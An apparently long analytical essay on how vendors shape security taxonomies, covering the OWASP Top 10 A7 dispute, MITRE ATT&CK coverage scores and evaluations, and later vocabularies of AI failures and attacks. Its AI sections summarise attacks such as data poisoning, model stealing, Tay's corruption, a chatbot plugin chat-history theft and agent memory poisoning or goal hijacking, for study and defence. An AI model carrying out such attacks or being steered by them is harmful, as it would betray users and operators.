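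CSO published Williams's reply on April 26 in *Contrast Security Responds to OWASP Top Ten Controversies* (2017), and Contrast reprinted it as *Adding "A7"* (Williams, 2017). Williams wrote that he had been teaching the idea for at least 15 years, that more than 20 vendors sold RASP, and that Contrast gained far more from established entries such as SQL injection. He also argued that the list had always included some problems before there was data to support them, such as cross-site request forgery in 2007. Van der Stock, who added that entry, later confirmed that there had been no data for it at the time, although nearly every application had the flaw.

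The history supports Williams's point about foresight. His point about the 20 vendors is weaker, because although Contrast would have shared the benefit with the others, it was the only one whose chief technology officer was writing the list.

In early May the OWASP employee who oversaw its projects wrote that he had seen no violation of OWASP's rules. He called the release the most open to date because OWASP had published both the draft and the data behind it. He also wrote that every edition has "perceived winners and losers" among vendors. If he was right, the rules allowed an executive to write a category that his own company's product addressed. TechBeacon explained that volunteer leaders, not OWASP, made the major decisions about each project.

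### New leaders and a different list

Williams and Wichers handed the project to van der Stock in late May, and he brought in Glas, Neil Smithline and Torsten Gigler. Participants at a London meeting in June agreed that the Top 10 should always have at least two unrelated leaders (OWASP, 2017). In August the new team announced that it would choose eight entries from data and two from a survey of security professionals, and that developers must be able to deal with every entry "without recourse to paid tools or services" (OWASP, 2017).

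The team reopened the call for data and collected figures on more than 114,000 applications, compared with about 50,000 for the draft. It also changed its measure to the share of applications with at least one flaw of a given type. If a scanner finds 500 cross-site scripting flaws in one application and none in nine others, a simple count gives 500, while the new measure gives 10%. This avoids some of the trouble that raw counts cause in MITRE's Top 25, because flaws that a tool can find repeatedly in one program no longer dominate the results.

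The final edition, published in November, included neither of the disputed categories (OWASP, 2017). It added one new entry based on the data, a flaw in how programs read XML files. It added two more, insecure deserialization and "Insufficient Logging and Monitoring", based on a survey that more than 500 people answered. The leaders skipped some higher-ranked survey answers because those were already on the list based on the data.

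"Insufficient Logging and Monitoring" kept A7's concern with detecting attacks but not its emphasis on blocking them. OWASP conceded that many people considered it a missing control rather than a weakness, the same objection made to A7, but accepted it once a survey had chosen it and developers could supply it without buying anything. The firewall vendor Imperva, which sells preventive controls, complained in *2017 OWASP Top 10* that logging is only reactive and that the list should favor preventive controls.

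### How strong the case for bias is

Williams had a clear conflict of interest, and it probably affected the draft. The data didn't support A7, the recommended remedies included the type of product he sold, and his company, Contrast, immediately began using the category in its advertising. None of this shows that he acted in bad faith. His concern may have predated the product, since a similar entry had been under consideration for years according to the draft, but only records from before Contrast existed could confirm that.

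The survey roughly shows what people other than Williams and Wichers would have chosen. Respondents also wanted an entry about detecting attacks, which suggests that this part of A7 reflected a common view among security professionals. The part that disappeared was automatic blocking and virtual patching, which RASP and WAF vendors sell. If commercial interest influenced A7, it most likely influenced that part. The comparison is imperfect because respondents could choose only from the categories offered, and many presumably worked for security firms.

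OWASP could correct the draft because it had published the text and the data before the list was final. Glas was an outsider when he first analyzed the data, and his blog posts led the new team to recruit him. Rival vendors had the knowledge to criticize A7 and a motive to do so. Contrast's advertising also helped by making the conflict of interest obvious, and a vendor that kept quiet about its product might have met less opposition.

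Commercial ties to the Top 10 continued after 2017. Of the 13 organizations that supplied data for the 2021 edition, 12 were application security companies. Contrast Security says Glas was by then a part-time adviser to its research group. There is no sign that these ties affected the list. OWASP's *Conflict of Interest* (2024), a policy its board adopted that September, covers everyone who takes part in its work.

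One case can't show how often vendors influence taxonomies or how often reviewers catch them. A7 became famous because the link between author, category and product was easy to see. Critics would find much less evidence if a vendor kept an unwelcome category off a list.

Attack-blocking products still entered the rules after A7 was removed. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) stopped letting firms review an application instead of installing protection. Since March 31, 2025, firms have had to run an automated product that detects and prevents attacks on their public-facing web applications. The standard gives a web application firewall as its example and requires firms to install the product "in front of" the application, which fits a firewall better than it fits the product Contrast was selling.

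## 2015 to 2026: MITRE ATT&CK and the measurement of security products

In the OWASP dispute, critics objected that an author of the list sold a product matching one of its categories. That complaint would be hard to make about ATT&CK, the catalog of attackers' methods that MITRE introduced in May 2015, because MITRE has no detection product to sell. But having a neutral steward hasn't kept commercial interests out of the catalog. Security firms supply much of its evidence, and they have turned it into a sales measure, a use that MITRE advises against.

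### Tactics, techniques and procedures

According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, ATT&CK grew out of a research project called FMX, which was studying how data from endpoints, the computers on a network, could reveal intruders who had already got in. MITRE began documenting how such intruders behave in 2013.

The catalog has three levels. A tactic is the attacker's aim, such as avoiding detection. A technique is a general way of achieving that aim, and a procedure is what a particular attacker did. For example, when an intruder runs a Windows utility to wipe the system logs, that action is the procedure, Indicator Removal is the technique, and Defense Evasion is the tactic. Version 11, from 2022, had 14 tactics and 191 techniques for company networks. MITRE's ATLAS, a later catalog of attacks on AI systems, uses a similar format.

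*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) explains that MITRE admits only groups and procedures that it has verified. That is a stricter test than the one applied to A7 in the OWASP draft. But someone, often a security firm, must first notice an intrusion and write about it. FireEye and Microsoft, for example, each published a report on the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign.

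Security firms can report only what they see on their customers' systems. Methods that leave few traces on monitored machines may reach ATT&CK late or never, and so may attacks on organizations that can't afford a security firm. This bias can arise without anyone intending it, and its size is hard to estimate because the same intrusions are probably missing from other public records too. MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that the biggest misconception they encounter is that ATT&CK is complete.

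### From a description to a score

Most detection products now label their rules with ATT&CK techniques. When a rule sets off an alert, the label helps an analyst work out what the intruder may be trying to do. The labels also make it easy to calculate a percentage:

Technique coverage = techniques with at least one detection rule ÷ all techniques in ATT&CK

Virkud and colleagues found at least 19 security vendors that used ATT&CK in advertisements. Vectra AI, for example, claimed ATT&CK coverage of over 90% in the title of a 2022 blog post. Of the security professionals surveyed in a 2020 study, 57% used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked. Consultants audit their clients' coverage, and insurers may start using it to set premiums. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

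In its guidance, MITRE warns users not to treat ATT&CK techniques as a checklist to tick off. It also warns that detecting one way of performing a technique isn't enough, because attackers may have many others.

Coverage counts every technique equally, regardless of how often attackers use it or how many variants a rule misses. Suppose a catalog has ten techniques and a company faces 100 attacks, each using one technique. Four of the techniques account for 90 of the attacks, and the other six account for the remaining 10. Product A has a rule for every technique, but each rule detects only one well-known variant and catches 20% of the attempts. Product B has rules only for the four common techniques and catches 80% of those attempts.

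| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Technique coverage | 10 of 10 = 100% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Attacks detected | 20% of 100 = 20 | 80% of 90 = 72 |

A buyer who compared coverage would choose A and miss 80 attacks instead of 28.

A would probably also raise more false alarms, because ordinary users use many of the same techniques. *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, from the research firm Forrester, gives the example of launching a Unix shell, the window in which people type commands. Some vendors admit the problem. Elastic's *Putting the MITRE ATT&CK evaluation into context* warns that alerts for everything in ATT&CK would overwhelm security teams.

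B's maker could also raise its coverage without detecting any more attacks, by adding labels to its existing rules. Virkud and colleagues describe a Splunk rule that looks for certain Windows programs starting PowerShell, a command tool. The rule carries six technique labels. They seem reasonable because the rule is broad, but they show how one rule can count as coverage of six techniques.

### What detection rules cover

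To see how commercial products use ATT&CK, Virkud and colleagues collected detection rules from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic in October 2022. They left out rules that had no ATT&CK labels or that the vendors had marked as outdated or unfinished, then counted how many of the 191 techniques had at least one rule.

| Product | Rules | Techniques covered | Coverage | Coverage counting only high-risk rules |
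|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | No risk scores |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% |

The last column counts only rules that the vendors scored as high risk, since analysts are likely to look at those alerts first. Coverage fell by about half for both products with risk scores. Carbon Black scores its rules by severity instead, and counting only the high-severity ones reduced its coverage much less, from 55% to 46%. Rules that analysts are likely to ignore therefore inflate coverage, but by different amounts in different products.

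Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Three of the researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques to work out why, and sometimes found more than one reason. For 21 techniques, the suggested ways of detecting them didn't work well, and MITRE admitted this for 14 of them. Thirteen techniques targeted systems other than the computers these products monitor. Eight took place on outside platforms, as when an attacker looks through a victim's social media. An endpoint product that claimed to cover every technique would probably need some rules that raise many false alarms, or some labeled with techniques they only loosely match.

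Vendors had a financial reason to cover as much of ATT&CK as possible, yet each left roughly half of it uncovered, which counts against the simplest theory of vendor bias. They also favored similar techniques. When the researchers ranked techniques by their share of each product's rules, the correlation between any two products was between 0.63 and 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sigma, a collection of 2,195 rules contributed by hundreds of people, covered 79% of techniques, but its priorities were moderately similar to the vendors'. This similarity suggests that the choice of techniques depends more on what is practical to detect than on what any one company sells, although some of Sigma's contributors may work for security vendors.

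The products' labels overlapped much less. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, including malware, software flaws and hacking groups, named in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a technique label. The labels matched perfectly for only one threat. For the hacking group FIN7, the three products used 14 techniques between them, with none in common.

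Some disagreement is reasonable, because two rules about the same group may detect different activities. Two nearly identical rules from Elastic and Splunk make a better comparison. Both flag certain uses of nslookup, a tool for looking up internet addresses. Elastic files this under Command and Control, so an analyst using Elastic would suspect an intruder was controlling the machine. Splunk files it under Exfiltration, which means stealing data, and both labels fit MITRE's descriptions.

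One MITRE employee told the researchers that such variety might be good. That may be true when experienced analysts use the labels to understand an attack. But the variety is a serious problem for anyone comparing products by coverage, because two nearly identical rules can count toward different techniques.

The study covers only endpoint detection, and only products whose rules the researchers could see. Most leading vendors keep theirs secret. The technical and marketing teams at one of the vendors welcomed the findings, and the marketing team hoped to use them to argue against the emphasis on coverage in product comparisons such as Gartner's Magic Quadrant.

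### Tests that vendors pay for

MITRE also tests products directly, in a program called ATT&CK Evaluations. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how staff choose a real group of attackers, study its methods and recreate an attack on a mock company network. They then record how each product responds at each step. This is better evidence than a count of rules because it tests whether the product detects an attack. But the test covers only a few of the ways an attacker could perform each technique.

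Participation is voluntary, and vendors have paid for the tests, as MITRE said of a round with 21 vendors (MITRE, 2020) and of the 2022 round. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) compares the test to an open-book exam because MITRE announces the attackers in advance and vendors can adjust their products during the test. Vendors receive a document setting out the scope but don't know which techniques MITRE will pick, according to a MITRE engineer quoted in MITRE's *Dark Reading* excerpt.

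MITRE publishes its methods and all participants' results, so outsiders can analyze them, as Shen, Li and colleagues did in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024). MITRE doesn't name a winner, and under its *Citation Policy*, updated in January 2025, vendors may not use words such as "won", "scored" or "ranked". Vendors must get approval for anything they publish about the tests, and MITRE can suspend the results of those who break the rules.

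Vendors still advertise scores from the ATT&CK evaluations. Techzine reports that SentinelOne advertised its 108 detections out of 109 in 2022 as 99% coverage. In 2023 Palo Alto Networks claimed the only "perfect score", but CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100%, using a looser definition of success under which a product could get credit for logging a step without raising an alert. Sophos advertised 100% detection in 2025, with a footnote limiting the figure to the "Configuration Change" run, in which vendors could adjust their settings. Forrester warns that a vendor claiming 100% is probably showing selected results, using unrealistic settings or treating a learning exercise as a competition.

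MITRE has to some extent encouraged vendors to advertise the evaluations. Trifiletti, writing for MITRE, explains that the program doesn't rank products, but one section of the article is called "Setting the Gold Standard". In the same article, a MITRE vice president compares the evaluations to safety certifications for builders.

In the 2024 round, MITRE made the test more realistic by adding harmless activity to the network, and it began recording how many alerts each product raised. According to Techzine, some vendors responded with settings designed for the test, including some that turned all kinds of harmless activity into alerts. Such settings made the results less realistic, because a real security team would struggle to find an attack among so many alerts. Techzine also reported that two-thirds of participants detected less than half of what they should have, and that Forrester considered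 the high scores unreliable.

In 2025 the average was almost 100%. By then the weaker participants had left, so the increase is poor evidence that products had improved.

### Why large vendors left

About 30 vendors took part in MITRE's evaluations in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would skip that year's test, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). All three said they wanted to concentrate on developing their products.

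Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, conceded that the tests took up a lot of vendors' time, that MITRE may have made the 2025 test too hard, and that it had let an annual forum for planning the tests with vendors lapse. The 2025 test included cloud systems, which a senior product manager at the software firm ManageEngine called "untested territory". Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, which took part in the 2025 test, wrote that the evaluations had become "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on publicity instead of security.

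Publicity may also explain why some vendors left. Microsoft had used its results in advertising as recently as December 2024. When Palo Alto Networks announced its withdrawal, it boasted of "100% technique-level detections" in the previous two rounds. A company that already advertises 100% has little to gain from another test and could easily do worse. This is a guess about motives, and the companies' own explanation may also be true.

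MITRE responded by giving vendors more say. It promised to bring back the forum for 2026 and invited contributors to help shape the test's design, objectives and metrics. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that MITRE also set up an advisory council for ATT&CK, including the evaluations, in February 2026. At least one vendor, Field Effect (2026), announced in May that it would take part in the 2026 evaluations. MITRE published the 2024 and 2025 results of its main test, Enterprise, in December of each year. It does not appear to have published results for a 2026 round by early December.

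In September 2026 SE Labs, a British testing company, launched a rival program called PIVOT with CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Sophos and Broadcom, which owns Carbon Black. PIVOT's testers imitate known hacking groups and follow each attack from start to finish. They distinguish between a product that stops an attack early and one that notices the attack but lets it continue, a difference that technique coverage can't show. SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027, after analysts from Gartner and Forrester check the evidence.

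Vendors also have influence over PIVOT. SE Labs ran a private pilot with several of them and is using their feedback to refine the program. Such feedback can make a test fairer, and Clancy's admission suggests that MITRE needed more of it. But both programs depend on vendors choosing to take part. Without any change to ATT&CK, vendors can choose a different test if one is hard enough to embarrass them.

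## 2019 to 2024: the first vocabularies for AI failures

In 2020, Microsoft and MITRE first used ATT&CK's format to describe attacks on machine learning systems, sorting failures by what an attacker did. Around the same time, other groups began collecting news stories about harm that AI had caused, which they sorted by who got hurt and how.

### Microsoft's list of attacks and accidents

Microsoft's 2019 list, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues), described 11 ways an attacker can make a machine learning system fail and six ways it can fail without an attacker. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and Jeffrey Snover worked for Microsoft. David O'Brien and Salome Viljoen were at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, and Kendra Albert was at Harvard Law School.

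The attacks include poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a system learns from, and perturbation, in which someone alters an input to get a wrong answer. In model stealing, an attacker reconstructs a model by sending it queries. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment where researchers recovered a credit-risk model within 10 minutes, using 1,150 queries. The unintended failures include "side effects", where a system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal. The deletion of Lemkin's database would fit this category reasonably well, although it was meant for systems that learn by trial and error.

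The list describes attacks in more detail than accidents. For each attack, it gives the security property at stake, how much the attacker must know and whether the attacker breaks any access rule. For each accident, it gives only a definition and an example. Seven of the 11 attacks break no access rule, because the attacker queries the system or feeds it data much as an ordinary user would. Passwords and permissions won't stop these attacks, which is a good reason for security teams to study them separately.

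Siva Kumar and colleagues tried out the list with 23 outside partners, standards organizations and governments. They wanted lawyers and policymakers to use it, and they prescribed no technical remedies. Inside Microsoft, the list led to two tools that suit its attacks better than its accidents. One is a threat model, which engineers use to look for possible attacks before releasing a system. The other is a "bug bar" for rating the severity of machine learning vulnerabilities.

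### From the Threat Matrix to ATLAS

In October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which dropped accidents. In *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), Microsoft called protecting machine learning systems "an infosec problem" and named security analysts as the main audience. It chose ATT&CK's layout, which has no place for accidents, because those analysts already knew it.

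The choice of audience and template is enough to explain why Microsoft's staff left out accidents this time. Microsoft sells security products and could gain if customers came to see AI failures as security problems, but its staff had included accidents a year earlier.

MITRE named 11 other participants: Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus, the security firm Deep Instinct, Two Six Labs, PricewaterhouseCoopers, the University of Toronto, Cardiff University, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. A September draft, *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), credits 36 people, including 14 from Microsoft and four from MITRE. Siva Kumar and Snover were among the Microsoft contributors, as was Hyrum Anderson, who later co-wrote the U.S. government's taxonomy.

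The draft describes six case studies of what it calls "real world attacks on production ML systems". People set out to do damage in only one, the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Two were exercises that Microsoft and Bosch ran on their own systems. In another, a researcher got into the code of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, through a configuration mistake, without using any machine learning technique. Researchers also fooled Proofpoint's email filter, and others rebuilt OpenAI's language model GPT-2 from public documentation, which is hard to call an attack. Such research can reveal a danger before criminals exploit it, but a count of these cases mostly shows what researchers have been working on. The draft itself warns that the matrix is "not a risk prioritization framework".

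The claims based on the matrix's accompanying statistics became broader as people repeated them. Microsoft quoted a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 30% of "all AI cyberattacks" through 2022 would use data poisoning, model theft or adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. The September draft had left out the word "AI", which made the forecast apply to all cyberattacks. Eidson repeated this broader claim in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* on MITRE's website in 2021, and also reported that 89% of organizations were not equipped to protect their machine learning systems. That figure came from Microsoft's survey of 28 organizations, 25 of which lacked the right tools.

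Charles Clancy, then MITRE's chief futurist, told an interviewer at the launch that people often overstate the risks of AI. He recalled a saying in the power industry that squirrels are the electric grid's most dangerous adversaries.

In 2021 MITRE renamed the matrix ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. New contributors included Citadel AI and the security vendors McAfee and Palo Alto Networks. The website opened that June with 16 tactics, 30 techniques and 13 case studies, according to MITRE (2021). Fourteen of the 16 tactics came directly from ATT&CK, so most of the structure predated the vendors' involvement.

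MITRE later added attacks on language models to ATLAS, based on cases that users or security researchers had discovered in 2023, including a way to steal a person's chat history through a ChatGPT plugin. An older case, an attack on a face-recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, cost more than $77 million, according to MITRE (2023). But the catalog still describes adversaries, and Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, criticized it for largely excluding unintended failures, such as a model that becomes less accurate as the world changes.

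### Who wrote NIST's taxonomy

NIST began its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2019, and its authors changed with almost every version. Elham Tabassi of NIST wrote the first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), with Kevin Burns, Michael Hadjimichael, Andres Molina-Markham and Julian Sexton of MITRE. In *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, April Galyardt, Nathan VanHoudnos and a colleague from the Software Engineering Institute urged NIST to take a broader perspective because the taxonomy would help shape policy. VanHoudnos also contributed to the Threat Matrix.

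In March 2023, a new draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and Apostol Vassilev of NIST replaced the first (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023). The finished edition, which NIST published in January 2024, added two authors from Robust Intelligence, Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson, and listed the company on its title page (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024). Robust Intelligence was a vendor of testing and protection for AI models.

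Cisco later bought Robust Intelligence. The next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists Fordyce and Anderson as Cisco employees. It also adds two authors, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST. On April 1, 2025, NIST posted a corrected copy so that the affiliations would reflect "recent corporate acquisitions", according to the report's publication page. Readers could therefore see who employed the authors, which many vendor-influenced documents do not show.

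The update added two vendor authors and greatly expanded the previous version, which had covered only predictive AI, such as systems that classify images. Robust Intelligence (2024) announced that it had co-written the update and that the biggest change was a new taxonomy for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The company, which stood to gain from such advice, listed remedies for the new attacks, including vulnerability scanning and "a real-time prompt injection detection solution".

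That is weak evidence of vendor bias. ChatGPT had been popular since late 2022, and an update that ignored generative AI would have looked out of date whoever wrote it. In 2019, when the taxonomy had no vendor authors, NIST and MITRE had already restricted it to attacks. The 2025 edition explicitly leaves out design flaws that cause failures without an adversary, "such as inaccuracy", and it describes common defenses and their limitations. If Robust Intelligence's interests influenced anything, it was most likely the choice of remedies for generative AI. That is hard to check because there is no earlier version of the generative AI part, written without the company, to compare it with.

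Anderson's career suggests a more ordinary reason why these vocabularies resemble one another: few people specialized in the subject, and those who did carried their terms from one employer to the next. He contributed to the Threat Matrix while at Microsoft, co-wrote the 2024 taxonomy as Robust Intelligence's chief technology officer and co-wrote the 2025 edition at Cisco.

NIST's taxonomy is voluntary but is intended to inform other standards. Senator Warner's bill would take its attack types from the report. In a company blog post about the 2025 edition, Anderson and Fordyce wrote that knowing about such vulnerabilities helps people write "more informed standards and policies".

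### Harms that reached the news

Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, the database was modeled on aviation, where U.S. law requires companies to report incidents. Aviation fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, which the database attributes to decades of safety improvements. No comparable law covered AI, so McGregor relied on the news. Users submit descriptions based on media reports, and editors decide whether each report concerns a new incident or one already in the database. The editors follow rules that they extend as new kinds of cases arrive.

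The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit consortium of businesses and other institutions, launched the database with 1,174 articles about 77 incidents, according to *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to a count cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). The average fell from about 15 reports per incident to four, probably because the database began with famous cases and later added many that few journalists covered.

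An entry needs only an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The AIAAIC Repository, which covers controversies as well as incidents, also accepts potential harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it defines an incident as an event that, among other things, "becomes public", so a failure that a company keeps hidden doesn't count as an incident.

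The OECD's 2024 definition is narrower. It requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting basic rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD is funded mainly by member governments, which removes one possible source of bias. However, its monitor also finds cases by scanning the news, and public funding doesn't give it access to companies' private records.

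Other researchers have written classifications to sort the incidents in these collections. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, classifies harm as tangible, such as injury or financial loss, or intangible, and distinguishes harm that has happened from harm that might happen. An event qualifies only if an analyst can identify someone harmed, a harmful event, an AI system and a direct link between the system's behavior and the harm. McGregor helped write a second scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), which records what a system was for, what technology it used and why it failed. Because news stories seldom explain the technology, analysts using GMF can mark a cause as "known" or "potential".

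Researchers at MIT published two more schemes. One sorts cases by cause, according to whether a person or an AI system was responsible, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The other sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains of harm. The AI Incident Database hosts all of these schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has applied any of them to every entry. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most reports had only basic details such as a title, a date and the company involved. A search by cause or type of harm therefore covers only the entries that somebody has classified.

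Reliance on the news affects which failures are included. A chatbot that insults thousands of people makes a good story, but a credit model that slowly becomes less accurate may never be reported, even if it costs people more. To measure this effect, a researcher would need to compare the published cases with an independent record of failures, such as companies' internal logs.

Huwyler classified 133 incidents that appeared in the AI Incident Database between May 30 and November 17, 2025. Misuse, a broad category that includes deepfakes, jailbreaks and employees' use of unapproved AI tools, accounted for 81 of them, or 61%. Another 36 involved unreliable outputs, such as made-up facts, and seven came from the supply chain. The other six categories, which include bias and drift (a gradual loss of accuracy), accounted for only nine. Huwyler thinks those six counts are low because companies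 don't disclose such failures.

The explanation is plausible, but the study can't test it because it has no unpublished failures for comparison. The study's methods section also contradicts its results, describing a sample from 2019 to 2025 in which unreliable outputs and bias were the most common failures. The figures give a rough idea of what the press covers and shouldn't be taken as failure rates.

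Commercial interests are involved in the AI Incident Database too. In the database's *Funding the AIID Part 1*, its operator, the Responsible AI Collaborative, announced a one-year trial of partnerships with AI safety and compliance organizations, led by Trustible, which sells AI governance software. Partners get "direct input into the development of the database" and early access to its data. Compliance firms have reason to want a long list of harms that rules might prevent, but nothing suggests that a partner has influenced an entry. The operator also has a less commercial partner, the Digital Safety Research Institute, which McGregor helped start, according to UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents* and the AI Incident Database's list of board members.

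By 2024 MITRE was also collecting incidents. Its *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a service, launched that September, through which trusted contributors share anonymized data about incidents in working AI systems. The service could bring in failures that never reach the press, but outsiders can't examine the records, so they would have trouble telling whether contributors mostly sent in attacks.

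McGregor has also moved closer to the security specialists' position. Writing for the AI Incident Database eight years after starting it, he warned that the effort was probably at an impasse and suggested that governments could begin with reports of AI security incidents. That may be easier to get through a legislature, but it would again give accidents lower priority than security incidents.

### Filing Tay twice

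Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24, shows what each approach misses. It learned from its conversations, and users worked together to feed it racist and offensive language, partly through a "repeat after me" command. It soon produced such language unprompted, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours of its release.

MITRE has a detailed ATLAS record of the event. The harm classifications would treat it quite differently if an analyst applied their published definitions:

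| Classification | How Tay fits |
|---|---|
| ATLAS | Users reach the bot through Twitter, exploit its feedback loop, poison its training data and degrade the model |
| CSET | Mainly intangible harm to the people who received the abuse |
| GMF | A chatbot that learned from conversations and failed because of bad training data |
| MIT, by cause | After deployment and intentional, but either the users or the bot could count as responsible |
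| OECD | An incident only if the abuse harmed a community or violated someone's rights |

A tester could use the ATLAS record to try the same attack on another chatbot. The record mentions "innocent users" but has no field for how many there were or what happened to them, so nobody could use it to compare Tay's harm with harm from other failures. The harm classifications make that comparison possible, but most of them leave out the sequence of steps in an attack. GMF records the technical cause, though an analyst working from news stories might have had to guess it.

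The choice of label also affects who seems responsible. Siva Kumar and colleagues filed Tay under poisoning, which emphasizes the users' behavior. A critic could as easily emphasize Microsoft's design, since the company let strangers train a public chatbot without adequate safeguards. Microsoft staff helped choose the label that was kinder to Microsoft, but it is also accurate, because the users did coordinate. A company trying to hide its mistake would also be unlikely to make it a standard example.

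### Attack types in the EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and policing, to withstand attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protection must cover a short list of problems, most with close equivalents in the attack taxonomies.

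| Named in Article 15(5) | Microsoft's 2019 list | NIST's 2025 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Poisoning attack | Data poisoning |
| Model poisoning | Closest matches: backdoors and supply chain attacks | Model poisoning |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Perturbation attack | Evasion |
| Confidentiality attacks | Model inversion, membership inference and model stealing | Privacy compromises |
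| Model flaws | No matching attack | No matching attack |

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act named data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding model poisoning, model evasion and confidentiality attacks, and the final law includes all three. The public drafts don't show who suggested these terms.

Robust Intelligence's work for NIST can't have been the source of the Act's terms, because negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, a month before the first edition with vendor authors came out. The Microsoft list and the Threat Matrix are early enough, and Siva Kumar and colleagues did hope to reach policymakers. But lawmakers didn't need either document, since they and the vendors would probably use the same terms if they had all read the same academic papers. Galyardt, VanHoudnos and their colleague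 noted that NIST's 2019 draft took its terms from the academic literature, and Microsoft itself dated academic warnings about these attacks to 2004.

The Act also covers accidents. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and it requires developers of systems that keep learning to guard against feedback loops. A separate duty to report any "serious incident" defines the term by harm, and covers much the same kinds of harm as the OECD's definition. But the Act names specific attacks, while it describes errors only in general terms. A company can test for "data poisoning" fairly easily because researchers have published methods for it, but to test for "errors, faults or inconsistencies" it must first decide which ones to look for.

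## 2025 to 2026: security firms classify the failures of AI agents

Once companies began giving language models tools and permission to act, security firms wrote new lists of what could go wrong. Microsoft published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025 and revised it in June 2026. Cisco and OWASP each published one in December 2025. Microsoft and Cisco sell security products, and some of OWASP's volunteers work for companies that do. All three lists include some accidents but cover attacks more fully.

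| | Microsoft | Cisco | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help engineers and security staff look for failures in agents | Classify attacks on AI systems and harmful content in one scheme | Name the ten most critical security risks of agents |
| Evidence | Staged attacks, internal review and interviews | Published research, datasets, standards and the firm's own testing | Expert contributions and review, illustrated with incidents |
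| Authors | Microsoft staff | Five Cisco researchers | More than 100 contributors |
| Remedies | Design advice that doesn't depend on a particular technology | Broad areas of control, with detailed mappings to follow | Mitigations alongside the risks |

### A taxonomy built by attacking agents

Microsoft's AI Red Team stages attacks on AI systems to find their flaws. Microsoft says the team began the first version of the taxonomy by collecting failures from its tests of the company's own agents. The team then asked other groups at Microsoft, including some that were building agents, to check the list, and interviewed outside developers. Pete Bryan led the work, and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who co-wrote Microsoft's 2019 list, contributed.

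The taxonomy separates security failures, which damage a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which harm users or society. Giving some people worse service than others, for example, is a safety failure. The taxonomy also distinguishes failures that are new with agents, such as those in messages between agents, from older ones such as bias and hallucination (made-up output), which matter more once a system can act.

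Microsoft's taxonomy allows for failures without an adversary, but its worked example is "memory poisoning", an attack that corrupts what an agent remembers in order to steal data later. The suggested remedies include requiring outside approval for changes to the agent's memory and limiting which parts of the system can access it, both of which developers could do without buying a Microsoft product.

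The 2026 revision added seven categories, which Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes:

- compromise of the plugins, prompt templates and other components that an agent loads
- hijacking of an agent's goal
- false claims of identity or permission between agents
- visual attacks on agents that operate a computer screen
- contamination of the context an agent builds up during a session
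- abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to outside tools
- disclosure of an agent's capabilities or internal design

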